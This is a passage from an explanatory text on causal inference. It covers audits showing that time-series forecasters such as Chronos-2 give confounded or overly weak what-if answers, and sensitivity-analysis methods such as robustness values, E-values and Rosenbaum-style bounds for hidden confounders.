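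A bank could instead remove inputs that applicants can manipulate, but these often predict well, so its forecasts would get worse. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes designing the predictor and the advice together, and reports less manipulation and better predictions when the advice is causal. Even applicants who really improve may be refused if the bank can make only a limited number of loans, since it may raise its threshold when more people qualify.

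### Chaotic systems

Answering a causal counterfactual means inferring the noise in a particular case, then rerunning the equations with one thing changed. In a chaotic system, this can fail even for someone who knows the equations, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error of 0.0001 doubles at every step, it reaches about 0.1 after 10 steps and about 100 after 20. Measuring the starting point ten times as accurately delays this by only three or four steps.

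In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated systems, including the Lorenz system. They estimated the system's states and noise from imperfect observations, then calculated how the system would have developed from a starting point shifted by 0.0001. The calculated path diverged from the reference path after about 500 time steps with the true parameters, about 300 with parameters estimated from the data, and about 10 with parameters drawn at random from the range that fitted the data.

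Meanwhile, their reconstruction of what actually happened remained accurate. New observations keep correcting the reconstruction, but none exist to correct the counterfactual path. A good fit to the recorded path is therefore weak evidence that the counterfactual path is right. For a model of logistic growth, which isn't chaotic and settles into a stable state, the counterfactuals remained close to the reference.

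The reference path leaves out the random disturbances that affected the simulated system, whereas a true counterfactual would keep them. This probably accounts for some of the reported error. However, any small error in inferring these disturbances would also eventually make the paths diverge. Questions about short periods or long-run averages are safer, since an average can be stable even when nobody can calculate the exact path.

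### What a well-posed query is still good for

If changing only an applicant's postcode changes a bank's decision, then the bank's predictor relies on the postcode, regardless of what postcodes cause. Someone contesting a decision needs this kind of answer. König and colleagues (2022) distinguish explanations for contesting a decision, which must be faithful to the predictor, from advice on how to act, which must be faithful to the world. A bank should therefore be willing to show an applicant that a temporary deposit would change its decision, even though it shouldn't advise making one.

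Queries are also a quick way to find errors. A doctor who removed asthma from a patient's record and saw the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia go up would know something was wrong with using the predictor to decide whom to admit. Shmueli and colleagues trace counterfactual explanations back to a classifier for websites with adult content. The explanation listed the words whose removal would change the label. If those words are harmless, the developers have found a spurious correlation to fix. Even a query far outside the data can be useful here, because an absurd output shows where the predictor shouldn't be used.

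A surprising answer can also suggest a hypothesis to test by other means. If a hotel's predictor responds strongly to Sunday prices, the hotel might try different prices on a few randomly chosen Sundays. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, use a similar approach to form hypotheses about the inside of a language model. They change the prompt while keeping the response fixed, measure how the probabilities of the response's words change, and train a small module to reproduce this change by editing the model's internal activations. The places where the edits matter most suggest which parts of the model respond to the changed prompt. Researchers can test each of these parts by replacing its activations and checking whether the output changes as expected.

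## Testing what-if forecasts where the true effect is known

Grading a what-if answer requires knowing the true effect, which ordinary records don't contain. Three studies from October 2026 tested forecasting networks on simulations and laboratory equipment, where the effect is known. Together they found three separate faults: confounded answers, responses that are too weak, and poor extrapolation to settings outside the historical data.

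### Forecasters that accept a plan

All three studies concern forecasters that accept covariates, which are other series recorded alongside the target (the series to forecast). The user supplies the past of every series and can also supply future values of a covariate, such as next month's promotions. Chronos-2, an Amazon model with 120 million parameters, is one of the most accurate. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chronos-2* that it needs no training on the user's data. It infers how the series are related from up to 8,192 past steps, then returns a range of likely values for up to 1,024 future steps. They trained it on real single series and on simulated systems of several series. Some of these systems come from random causal graphs, but the model was trained only to forecast series as they unfolded, not to predict the result of an intervention.

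Such a model makes scenario planning very easy, since a retailer only has to run it on two promotion calendars and subtract one forecast from the other. Ansari and colleagues tested scenarios like these for one store. Without promotions, the sales forecast fell to the bottom of its usual range, and with heavy promotions it rose to the top. For a permanent promotion, which the history did not contain, the model forecast high sales with a much wider range of uncertainty. When they raised or lowered the future number of customers by 20 percent, forecast sales moved in the same direction. They conclude that the model can serve as "a simulator for strategic planning".

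In these examples, the forecast responds to the plan in a plausible direction. It would do the same if it reflected only associations, for instance because the store ran its promotions in weeks that were busy anyway. *What if forecasting price effects in retail*, a tutorial from the forecasting company Nixtla, warns of this problem for retail prices. Nixtla recommends running price experiments or, without them, using differences between scenarios only as a guide to the direction of the effect. But confounding can also reverse the direction, as it often did in the bookings of the nine European hotels.

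### The confounding gap

Bai measures how much confounding an answer contains by posing the same query after two kinds of history. In one, a common cause Z drives both the input X and the outcome Y. In the other, X varies at random and everything else is the same. The confounding gap is

average answer after confounded history − average answer after randomized history.

In the running example, a forecaster that returns the association would output 2 after the first history and 1 after the second, a gap of 1. A forecaster that returns the causal effect would output 1 both times. We can compute the gap without knowing the true effect.

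We should expect a gap because the answers of a best passive predictor contain the confounding term explained earlier. If the predictor isn't given the future of Z, it also uses the planned X as evidence about Z, so a hotel's forecast for a plan with high prices includes the guests that high demand would bring. Developers can avoid this by changing the training data, or users can supply the future of Z, provided that the network then adjusts for it.

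The main test uses simulated series with the equations

Zₜ = 0.6Zₜ₋₁ + noise,
Xₜ = 0.5Xₜ₋₁ + αZₜ₋₁ + noise,
Yₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + βXₜ + γZₜ₋₁ + noise.

The effect β is 1 unless stated otherwise, and α is 0 in the randomized histories. Bai tried 25 combinations of α and γ, with both parameters between 0 and 1.5. The query raises X by one standard deviation from the end of a 512-step history onward. The main measure is the change in the first forecast step per unit of X. The forecaster receives no values of Z in one condition, only past values in another, and both past and future values in the third. Bai preregistered the audit, fixing the test conditions and the criteria for judging the results before running the networks. A log records three later changes.

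For comparison, Bai fitted an ordinary least-squares regression to the same histories. The regression's gap agrees with a formula derived from the equations, and disappears when the future of Z is available. When only the past is available, the regression fills in the missing values of Z from the planned X, so the gap remains. The first step does not require this, because it is affected by the last value of Z in the history, so a best predictor could get that step right from the past of Z alone.

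### Four forecasters compared with least squares

The other three models in the audit are TiRex-2, a recurrent network; TabPFN-TS, which applies the prior-data fitted network TabPFN to time series; and Google's TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-2.5 handles covariates through a separate linear regression and forecasts what the regression leaves unexplained.

With Z hidden, the average gap was 0.41 for least squares, 0.62 for TiRex-2 and 0.77 for Chronos-2. Bai ran the other two models on fewer combinations of α and γ, so the table compares each model's gap with the one predicted for least squares under the same conditions.

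| | Gap as a multiple of least squares, Z hidden | Share of the gap left when the future of Z is supplied | Answer after randomized history, future of Z supplied (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 58% | 0.97 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 107% | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 89% | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with regression | 1.26 | 88% | 1.32 |

Three of the networks were more confounded than least squares. The least-squares regression accounts for the previous value of Y, whereas these networks give roughly the same results as a regression of Y on X alone. Earlier values of Z raised earlier values of Y, which affect the current value, so a regression that ignores the past of Y includes this accumulated confounding as well. A formula based on this explanation predicts the gaps of all three networks to within about 17 percent.

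Giving the models the past of Z hardly changed their forecasts. Chronos-2's average gap was 0.73 with it and 0.77 without it, and TiRex-2's was 0.62 in both cases. The past of Z contains what is needed for the first step, so the models failed to use available information.

When the models were also given future values of Z, Chronos-2 adjusted for part of the confounding and TabPFN-TS adjusted for very little of it. TiRex-2's forecast instead came to depend so heavily on Z that it responded less to X. At the largest γ, its estimate after a randomized history fell to 0.09.

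Bai also set β to 0, so that X had no effect on Y. Given confounded histories, Chronos-2 still estimated an effect of 0.47, TiRex-2 0.48, TabPFN-TS 0.44 and TimesFM-2.5 0.72, compared with 0.42 for least squares. Given randomized histories, all of them correctly estimated about 0. Lengthening the histories to 2,048 steps brought the estimates from randomized histories closer to the true effect, but did not remove the bias from confounding.

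To test whether forecasters do poorly only because passive data don't determine the effect, Bai built pairs of systems like the running example and its twin. Within each pair, X and Y have the same variances and covariance, but the effect of X differs. When Z is hidden, a method should give the same answer for both systems, and all the methods came close to that. When Z is supplied, the effect is identifiable, so an ideal method would recover the full difference between the two effects. Least squares recovered 100 percent of it, Chronos-2 75 percent and TiRex-2 34 percent.

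Least squares had the advantage of regressing Y on exactly the variables in Y's equation, which users can rarely be sure of doing. But Bai found similar faults on systems with curved relationships, using a regression that doesn't assume straight lines as the comparison. Chronos-2 did better on those systems, with only 16 percent of its gap remaining once it had the future values of Z.

The identifiable cases also depend on the user's assumption that X does not affect Z. The user makes this assumption by entering the same future for Z under both plans, and the network provides no way to check it.

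A separate benchmark, DoTime, shows that a model can forecast outcomes accurately and still misjudge effects. On its 12,150 simulated cases, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted the level of the outcome better than any other method that had to learn from the data. But they got the direction of the effect right only 68 and 67 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a plain regression without adjustment.

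### Information the forecasts leave unused

The networks' internal activations contain more causal information than their forecasts do. Bai trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict facts about a simulated system from these activations. For Chronos-2, a probe was 96 percent accurate at detecting whether X had been randomized, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Another probe explained 71 percent of the variance in the true effect when the history was confounded and 80 percent when it was randomized. The results for TiRex-2 were similar or better.

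The network's activations evidently preserve, in an accessible form, much of the information needed to calculate the effect. Bai makes the stronger claim that the network represents both the confounding and the effect but outputs the association anyway. The histories in this test included Z, so they contained everything needed to calculate the effect, and a probe given simple regression statistics from the same histories did almost perfectly. The probes on the activations were trained on simulated systems with known effects, so their success doesn't show that the network itself has calculated an effect. It does suggest that a little further training might be enough to make the forecasts use the information.

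### Wind and light tunnels

Bai then tested the forecasters on two physical systems, the light tunnel described earlier and a similar wind tunnel. In the wind tunnel, X is the power of the intake fan, Z is the power of the exhaust fan and Y is the air pressure. A computer varies the two fans independently, so a regression on the whole dataset gives the true effect. But within a window of 576 measurements, the fans' power often rises and falls together by chance, which biases a regression that leaves out Z just as a common cause would.

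The networks failed in a different way than in the simulations. In the wind tunnel, Chronos-2 returned 33 to 47 percent of the true effect, depending on which Z data it received, and TiRex-2 returned 18 to 22 percent. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2 returned 56 to 84 percent. The estimated effects hardly depended on how strongly X and Z were correlated in the window, but they were too weak for this to indicate successful adjustment.

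A model that responds weakly to an intervention can still estimate its effect more accurately. Without Z, least squares had a typical error of 21 in the wind tunnel, where the true effect is 16, because its estimates varied so much between windows, while Chronos-2 had an error of 13. When future values of Z were available, least squares had an error of 8 and Chronos-2 had an error of 10.5.

### Repair by training on randomized series

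To repair Chronos-2, Bai trained it for a few more minutes on 3,000 simulated series in which X was randomized. The training task was still ordinary forecasting. This extra training may make the network worse at forecasting other series, so the preregistered goal was to cut the gap by at least half while raising the error on a standard set of hourly series by no more than 5 percent.

| Version of Chronos-2 | Reduction of the gap (past of Z only / future too) | Effect reported when there is none | Rise in forecast error (mean / median) |
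|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.47 | – |
| All weights retrained | 78% / 82% | 0.25 | 47% / 10% |
| The same, with replay | 83% / 82% | 0.32 | 10% / 11% |
| Small add-on trained, with replay | 54% / 63% | 0.41 | 1% / 2% |

Replay means mixing in series from a simulator that the original developers used. This prevented most of the largest losses in forecast accuracy, but replaying real series from another source did not. The version in the last row keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. It meets the preregistered goal, but Bai tried nineteen variants in all and designed the two that succeeded after finding an error in how the loss in forecast accuracy had been calculated. The successful recipe gave similar results with three random seeds.

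This version mainly brings Chronos-2's estimates close to those of ordinary regression. The true effect is 1. With confounded histories and only past values of Z available, the model's estimate fell from 1.72 to 1.46, close to the 1.42 from least squares. Where there is no effect, it still estimates one of 0.41. Retraining all the weights removes more of the confounding but reduces accuracy more.

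How well the repair works also depends on what the training simulator contains. In an early variant, X always had a positive effect in the training series, and the network predicted an effect of 0.24 even after randomized histories in which X did nothing. For negative effects, the variant with all weights retrained reduced the gap by only 15 and 44 percent. This variant's estimates were 65 to 73 percent of the true effect in the wind tunnel, an improvement, but 164 to 209 percent in the light tunnel. On TiRex-2, the same training reduced the gap by only 29 and 42 percent.

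Simpler fixes did not work. For example, adding randomized series from similar systems to the history strengthened the response after randomized histories but did not change the answers after confounded ones. Bai advises treating the difference between two forecasts as an effect only when the history comes from an experiment.

### Weak responses in engineering systems

Even with an experimental history, a forecaster can fail what-if tests by responding too weakly. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) examined this problem on simulated engineering systems, such as a mass on a spring pushed by outside forces. The past inputs were random, so nothing confounded them. Won changed the future input in six ways, such as doubling it or switching it off, and compared the predicted change in output with the true one.

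Chronos-2 usually predicted the right direction of change, but its predicted changes were 0.33 to 0.80 times as large as the true ones, depending on the system. TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS hardly responded. By default they relate the output to the input at the same moment, whereas a push on a spring has most of its effect later. When Won added 32 delayed copies of the input as covariates, TimesFM-2.5 responded with about the right strength, but its predictions were still inaccurate.

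The next table shows the what-if error after 1,024 past steps. An error of 0 means a perfect answer, and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The classical methods come from system identification, a branch of engineering that fits equations to recorded inputs and outputs. For each system, the classical figure is the error of whichever of six such methods did best in the test, which favors the classical methods somewhat.

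| System | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 after further training | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed, gradual response | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Two vibrations at once | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Spring that stiffens | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Response that saturates | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Spring with friction | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Spring with hysteresis | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

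(With hysteresis, the force depends on how the spring moved earlier.)

More data did not close the gap. For the mass on a spring, Chronos-2 still had an error of 0.57 after 8,192 steps, while a classical method reached 0.02 after 256. Multiplying the answers by a constant would not help much either, because the predicted response also has the wrong shape over time. Chronos-2 did better when Won added random noise to the recorded output, although noise makes classical methods worse. Averaging four forecasts from such noisy histories reduced the error for the mass on a spring from 0.67 to 0.36. Noise may help because clean mechanical records look unlike the data Chronos-2 was trained on.

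Further training supports this explanation. Won trained Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on 3,000 simulated series from the first five systems in the table, which raised its responses to between 0.83 and 0.96 of the true size. It then beat the classical methods on the saturating system and, by a small margin, on the spring with friction, which was not in the training data. A smaller specialized network trained on the same series did nearly as well, so most of the improvement comes from the data. For an engineer who knows the form of the equations, fitting them is still the better choice, because it gave errors close to zero on the three nonlinear systems where Won tried it.

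On real equipment, classical methods remained clearly better in three of four cases. In one of these, an electronic circuit that behaves like a vibrating spring, the further training made the forecasts worse, partly because the circuit vibrates faster than the simulated systems. The further training also raised the typical error on unrelated hourly series by 29 percent. Bai's replay method might reduce that increase, but nobody has reported trying it on Won's systems.

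Bai found that Chronos-2 responds somewhat too weakly after randomized histories, and too strongly after confounded ones because the association there exceeds the effect. Won's finding that the model responds too weakly therefore need not contradict Bai's finding that it responds too strongly.

### Settings outside the history

A forecaster that is right about past settings may be wrong about new ones. In *WHATIF-BENCH*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that tests this with 37,665 forecasting tasks. Its 100 target series come from simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The researchers used formulas to add the effects of the covariates, because the simulators often failed or behaved erratically at extreme settings.

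In each task, the history contains 1 to 64 events that temporarily change one to five covariates. The model then forecasts the target during a new event, which either repeats an earlier setting or goes beyond all earlier settings. Past events multiply a covariate by at most 8, while the new event can multiply it by up to 20. The skill score is the typical percentage by which a model's error is lower than the error from repeating the last observed value.

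| | All tasks | Repeated settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

The two language models scored highest, although they were given only numbers and placeholder names, so they couldn't use knowledge of traffic or water networks. They took about five minutes per forecast, compared with less than half a second for most forecasting networks. The best forecasting network, t0-gamma, had a skill of 64.5 percent over all tasks, while Chronos-2 had 50.8 percent. Across all models, skill ranged from 48 to 85 percent on repeated settings and from −7 to 50 percent on new ones.

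New settings were much harder when several covariates changed together. Both language models had a skill of 75 percent with one covariate, but with five covariates Claude fell to 19 percent and Gemini to 15 percent, below t0-gamma at 27 percent. Seeing more past events helped, with Claude's skill on new settings rising from 24 percent after one event to 58 percent after 64.

The ranking depends on the measure. By share of head-to-head comparisons won, Claude leads on single-value forecasts, and t0-gamma leads when the score covers the whole range of likely values, which the language models did not provide. The comparison between repeated and new settings also depends on the baseline. Relative to linear regression, which fails badly on new settings, Chronos-2 and three other networks did about as well on new settings as on repeated ones, or better.

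Some of the new settings are also extreme. In one of the traffic formulas, delay grows exponentially, so multiplying the covariate by 8 adds about 13,000 to the delay in the simulator's units, and multiplying it by 13 adds about 3 million. No real road behaves like this. Ashok and colleagues say they are testing whether models learn a relationship from the history, not whether the relationship is physically right. But a history that stops at 8 can't show whether the growth continues, which is another form of the overlap problem. A model may therefore score low on such a task because it made a reasonable guess that was wrong.

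The benchmark contains no hidden causes and no irrelevant covariates, so a high score is not evidence that a model can handle confounding. Some of its tasks also contain too few events to work out each covariate's effect.

### Small versions of the tests

A planner can check for each of the three faults without a large benchmark. For extrapolation, she can hold back the periods when an input was most extreme, forecast them from the remaining history, and compare the errors with those for ordinary periods. This tests forecasts rather than effects, since the largest promotions may have coincided with holidays, but large errors are a good reason not to ask about settings outside the history.

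Replacing an input's true future values with those from another period tests whether a forecaster uses that input at all. Won did this on real equipment. On one standard benchmark, the error of Chronos-2 rose from 0.56 to about 1.24, while the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS stayed the same, so those two models were not using the input. A rise in error does not show that the predicted effect is right, because an input that is associated with the outcome but does not cause it can also improve forecasts. Measuring the strength of the response requires a simulated system that reacts about as quickly as the real one and has random past inputs.

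The confounding gap needs only a short simulation. The planner can generate 500 cases from the running example, supply X, Y and Z as the history, and compare the forecasts for X = 1 and X = 0 with the same future Z. She then repeats this with a history in which X is random. Four kinds of forecaster would give these answers:

| | After confounded history | After randomized history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
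| Returns the causal effect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the association | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds half as strongly as the association | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither a gap of zero nor the correct effect size proves anything by itself. A forecaster that ignores X, as TimesFM-2.5 did without its regression in Bai's audit, also has a gap of zero. A forecaster that responds half as strongly as the association gives the correct answer of 1 after the confounded history, but only because its two errors cancel. It would also answer 1 for the twin, where the effect is 0.

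A shrinking gap can mislead in the same way. In one of Bai's attempted repairs, the gap fell by 55 percent, mostly because the answer after randomized histories rose from 0.75 to 1.13, past the true value of 1. The answer after confounded histories fell only from 1.72 to 1.57. It is therefore important to report both answers along with the gap, and to include systems where the effect is zero or negative. Passing on all of them is evidence only about systems like the simulated ones. The repaired Chronos-2's response was still too weak in one real system and too strong in another.

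Real records can replace the simulation if they include periods with and without confounding, for example because a shop once set its prices at random for a month. Bai tried this on public data from an electricity transformer, using one measure of its load as the input and its temperature as the outcome. The estimated confounding hardly varied between periods, so the gap was close to zero for every model and therefore uninformative. Least squares estimated the effect at −0.25 and Chronos-2 at +0.08, and there was no way to tell from the data which was closer to the truth. Bai concludes that what-if answers can't be validated from such records, which leaves simulations or an experiment.

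## Bounding what a hidden common cause could do

When researchers can't run an experiment, they can still use confounding sensitivity analysis to calculate how wrong a hidden confounder could make an estimated effect. The result is a conditional claim, such as that the effect is positive unless the confounder explains more than a certain share of the variation in X and Y.

### The omitted-variable formula

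As the running example showed, leaving a confounder Z out of a linear model changes the slope of Y on X by

bias = γ · δ,

where γ is the coefficient of Z in the equation for Y and δ = Cov(Z, X)/Var(X) is the slope of Z on X. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call them the confounder's impact and its imbalance. The bias is 2 · 0.5 = 1 in the original model and 3.2 · 0.625 = 2 in its twin, so an observed slope of 2 fits an effect of 1 or of 0.

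Cinelli and Hazlett apply the formula to a survey of people from Darfur, where government forces and militias attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. After adjustment for village, gender and other variables, people injured in these attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. But people near the center of a village may have been more likely to be injured and may also have had different attitudes. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the center, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.4 to explain the whole estimate. An effect that large seems implausible in small villages whose centers and outskirts are much alike.

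This works well for a confounder with natural units, but "political attitudes" have none. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the formula in terms of shares of variance:

|bias| = √( R²_Y · R²_X / (1 − R²_X) ) · s_Y / s_X.

R²_X is the share of the variation in X that Z explains, after removing whatever the recorded variables explain. R²_Y is the share that Z explains of the variation in Y left over by X and the recorded variables. The standard deviations of these two remainders are s_X and s_Y. In the running example, s_X² is 2 and s_Y² is 3, the mean squared error of the best predictor. Limits on the two shares then give a range for the effect:

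| Largest share of X explained by Z | Largest share of the rest of Y explained by Z | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.87 to 2.13 |
| 50% (as in the original model) | 67% | 1 to 3 |
| 78% (as in the twin) | 75% | 0 to 4 |

The ranges extend in both directions because a hidden cause can make an effect look smaller as well as larger. The formula also covers several hidden causes acting together, even nonlinearly, though it may then overstate the bias.

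The records determine the width of each range but not which row applies, so surviving a sensitivity analysis is not evidence that there is no hidden confounder.

### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett summarize such a table in one number. The robustness value is the share of both X and Y that a hidden cause would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. If X explains a share R² of the variation in Y left over by the recorded variables, and f² = R²/(1 − R²), then

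RV = ½ · ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ).

In the running example, R² is 8/11, so f² is 8/3 and the robustness value is 77.5 percent. A hidden cause that explains less than this share of both X and Y can't account for the whole slope. The original model's Z is below the threshold, at 50 percent for X and 67 percent for Y, but it still doubles the apparent effect. When the size of an effect matters as well as its sign, it is therefore useful to calculate the value for a smaller change too. To halve the slope, a hidden cause would have to explain about 55 percent of each.

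The Darfur estimate has a robustness value of 13.9 percent, but confounding of 7.6 percent would be enough to make it statistically insignificant. A hidden cause that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2 percent of the variation in injuries to eliminate the estimate.

More records don't make an estimate more robust to confounding. If a regression on a million records gives a coefficient ten times its standard error, the evidence of an association is overwhelming, but the estimate's robustness value is only about 1 percent. This matters for deep learning because its datasets are often large enough to make very weak associations statistically significant.

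### The E-value

Medical studies often report a risk ratio, which is the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in another. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a measure for such studies. Suppose a hidden cause multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most a, and is at most b times as common in one treatment group as in the other. It can then change the risk ratio by at most a factor of

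B = ab / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the value that a and b must both reach for B to equal the observed risk ratio RR:

E = RR + √( RR · (RR − 1) ).

A risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of 2 + √2, or about 3.41. For a risk ratio below 1, one first takes its inverse.

VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants. The study adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk and was twice as common among mothers who didn't breastfeed, B would be 1.6 and the true risk ratio would still be at least 2.4. The E-value is 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower confidence limit of 1.8.

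Their other examples show that an association with a smaller p-value is not always more robust to confounding. The association between breastfeeding and less childhood leukemia has a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. The association with ovarian cancer in mothers has a larger p-value, 0.006, but its E-value is 3.4.

A hidden common cause can't explain away the association if its links to the exposure and the outcome are both weaker than the E-value. If both links are at least that strong, it could explain the association away but might not, because a rare hidden cause produces less bias than a common one.

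### Limits on who gets treated

Other methods limit only how strongly a hidden cause affects treatment. They use the odds of treatment, meaning the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it. In the model that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed in 1987, two cases with the same recorded features x but different hidden values u₁ and u₂ satisfy

1/Γ ≤ odds(x, u₁) / odds(x, u₂) ≤ Γ.

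If Γ = 1, the hidden cause has no influence on treatment. If Γ = 2, a patient's odds of getting treated may be up to twice those of another patient who appears identical.

Suppose a researcher matches treated patients with untreated ones who have the same recorded features. In ten pairs exactly one patient recovers, and in nine of these it is the treated one. If treatment does nothing and there is no hidden confounding, the recovered patient in each pair is equally likely to be the treated or the untreated one, and the probability of nine or more treated recoveries is 0.011. With Γ = 2, the probability that the recovered patient is the treated one could be up to 2/3 in each pair, and the probability of nine or more could be as high as 0.104. With Γ = 1.5, it is at most 0.046. The finding therefore stays significant at the usual 0.05 threshold with Γ = 1.5 but could lose significance with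 Γ = 2.

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares each hidden value with the average for cases with the same features:

1/Γ ≤ odds(x) / odds(x, u) ≤ Γ.

Two hidden values can each differ from the average by a factor of Γ in opposite directions, so they can differ from each other by up to Γ². A Γ of 2 therefore allows more confounding here than in Rosenbaum's model.

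Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, express the same limit in a form that makes the bounds easy to calculate. Any hidden value must be between 1/Γ and Γ times as common among untreated cases as among treated ones. Suppose half of all patients get a drug, and 30 percent of the treated and 50 percent of the untreated relapse. In the worst case, the hidden cause fully determines who would relapse on the drug. With Γ = 2, such patients could be half to twice as common among the untreated, or 15 to 60 percent of them. If everyone took the drug, between 22.5 and 45 percent would relapse. The same calculation for patients without the drug gives the rest of the table:

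| Γ | Relapse if all are treated | Relapse if none are treated | Effect of the drug (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | −20 |
| 1.5 | 25% to 37.5% | 41.7% to 58.3% | −33.3 to −4.2 |
| 2 | 22.5% to 45% | 37.5% to 62.5% | −40 to +7.5 |
| No limit | 15% to 65% | 25% to 75% | −60 to +40 |

The range for the effect first includes zero at Γ = 1.67, the ratio of the two relapse rates (50/30). Researchers often report this threshold, according to *A Neural Framework for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Imrie and colleagues, 2023). The E-value for the same data is higher, 2.7, because it also limits how strongly the hidden cause affects relapse. Both numbers describe the same evidence, so a reader comparing studies has to check which measure each one used.

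### Neural networks that compute bounds

*Long Story Short* (2021) extends the omitted-variable formula to effects that machine learning methods estimate, including those in the partially linear model that double machine learning uses. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives the tightest possible bounds for a generalized marginal sensitivity model, which also covers continuous treatments and treatments that change over time.

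Other combinations have no known formula. NeuralCSA, the method in *A Neural Framework*, instead searches for the worst case with two normalizing flows, the reversible networks described earlier:

1. The first network learns to turn a normally distributed hidden variable into outcomes that match the records for each treatment and set of features.
2. The second changes the distribution of the hidden variable, as an intervention on the treatment would, so as to make the answer as large as possible without exceeding the limit Γ.
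3. Repeating the second step for the smallest possible answer gives the lower bound.

In this construction, the hidden variable fully determines the outcome for a given treatment and set of features. Frauen, Imrie and colleagues prove that this assumption loses no generality, because their sensitivity models limit only the hidden cause's link to treatment. On simulated data, the bounds nearly matched the exact bounds in cases where a formula for the exact bounds exists.

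The method also handles several outcomes at once. The team used intensive care records to estimate an upper bound on the probability that mechanical ventilation would give a patient both a heart rate of at least 115 and a blood pressure of at least 90. For one untreated patient, this worst-case probability was moderate with Γ = 2 and much larger with Γ = 4. A doctor who suspects an undetected illness strong enough to justify Γ = 4 might decide against ventilation.

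The choice of sensitivity model can greatly change the width of the bounds. The team also simulated an outcome and a hidden confounder for these patients, so the true effects were known. For each sensitivity model, they used the smallest limit on the confounder's influence that guaranteed correct bounds for half of the test patients. For the marginal sensitivity model, that limit was Γ = 5.48, and the bounds contained the true effect for 91 percent of patients, with a median width of 0.77. With a model that limits the confounder's average influence instead of its largest influence, the bounds contained the true effect for 54 percent, with a median width of 0.31. The marginal model's bounds were far wider than necessary because a few extreme values of the confounder raised the limit for every patient.

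*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a simpler sensitivity parameter, a single number between −1 and 1 that measures the association between treatment and outcome due to hidden confounding. Unlike Γ, this number has a sign, so a user who knows the direction of the confounding can take it into account.

### Pretrained networks for bounds

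Most of these methods require a new calculation for each new dataset or value of Γ. Javurek and colleagues do the heavy computation in advance by training a prior-data fitted network. A user supplies a dataset, a case, a treatment and a value of Γ, and the network returns lower and upper bounds on the expected outcome, each with a measure of its uncertainty.

Simulating a causal model reveals its true effect, but not how much the effect could differ in other models that fit the same records. The team therefore had to compute the bounds for each simulated model to create training examples. They maximized the outcome minus a penalty λ for the amount of confounding, and gradually lowered λ. Starting each search from the previous solution made the process 1.9 times as fast as starting afresh.

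They trained the network for about 20 hours on 10,000 simulated datasets. On new simulated datasets, its 90 percent intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3 percent of the time and the true lower bound 89.5 percent of the time. A batch of answers took about three seconds, so a user can check many values of Γ instead of just one at the end of a study.

Predicting bounds also avoids a weakness of causal foundation models that return a distribution over effects. Javurek and colleagues note that the simulator alone determines the shape of such a distribution within the bounds.

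The evidence for the pretrained network is still limited to simulated data with a binary treatment and to the marginal sensitivity model, which already has exact formulas. The approach would be more useful for sensitivity models without them, but the team has not yet reported a trained network for one.

### How strong a confounder is plausible?

A robustness value of 13.9 percent is reassuring only if a confounder that strong is unlikely. Researchers usually judge this by comparing the hidden cause with a recorded one. In Darfur, attackers targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the most important personal characteristic in determining who was injured within a village. Cinelli and Hazlett calculate that a hidden cause as strong as gender would explain at most 12 percent of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1 percent of the remaining variation in injuries. Accounting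 for it would leave 77 percent of the estimate. Accounting for a hidden cause three times as strong would leave 32 percent, and the estimate might no longer be statistically significant.

Simply reading a recorded variable's strength off the regression can mislead, because the hidden confounder distorts that too. Cinelli and Hazlett show this with a recorded cause V and a hidden cause Z that play identical roles:

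X = V + Z + noise,
Y = V + Z + noise,

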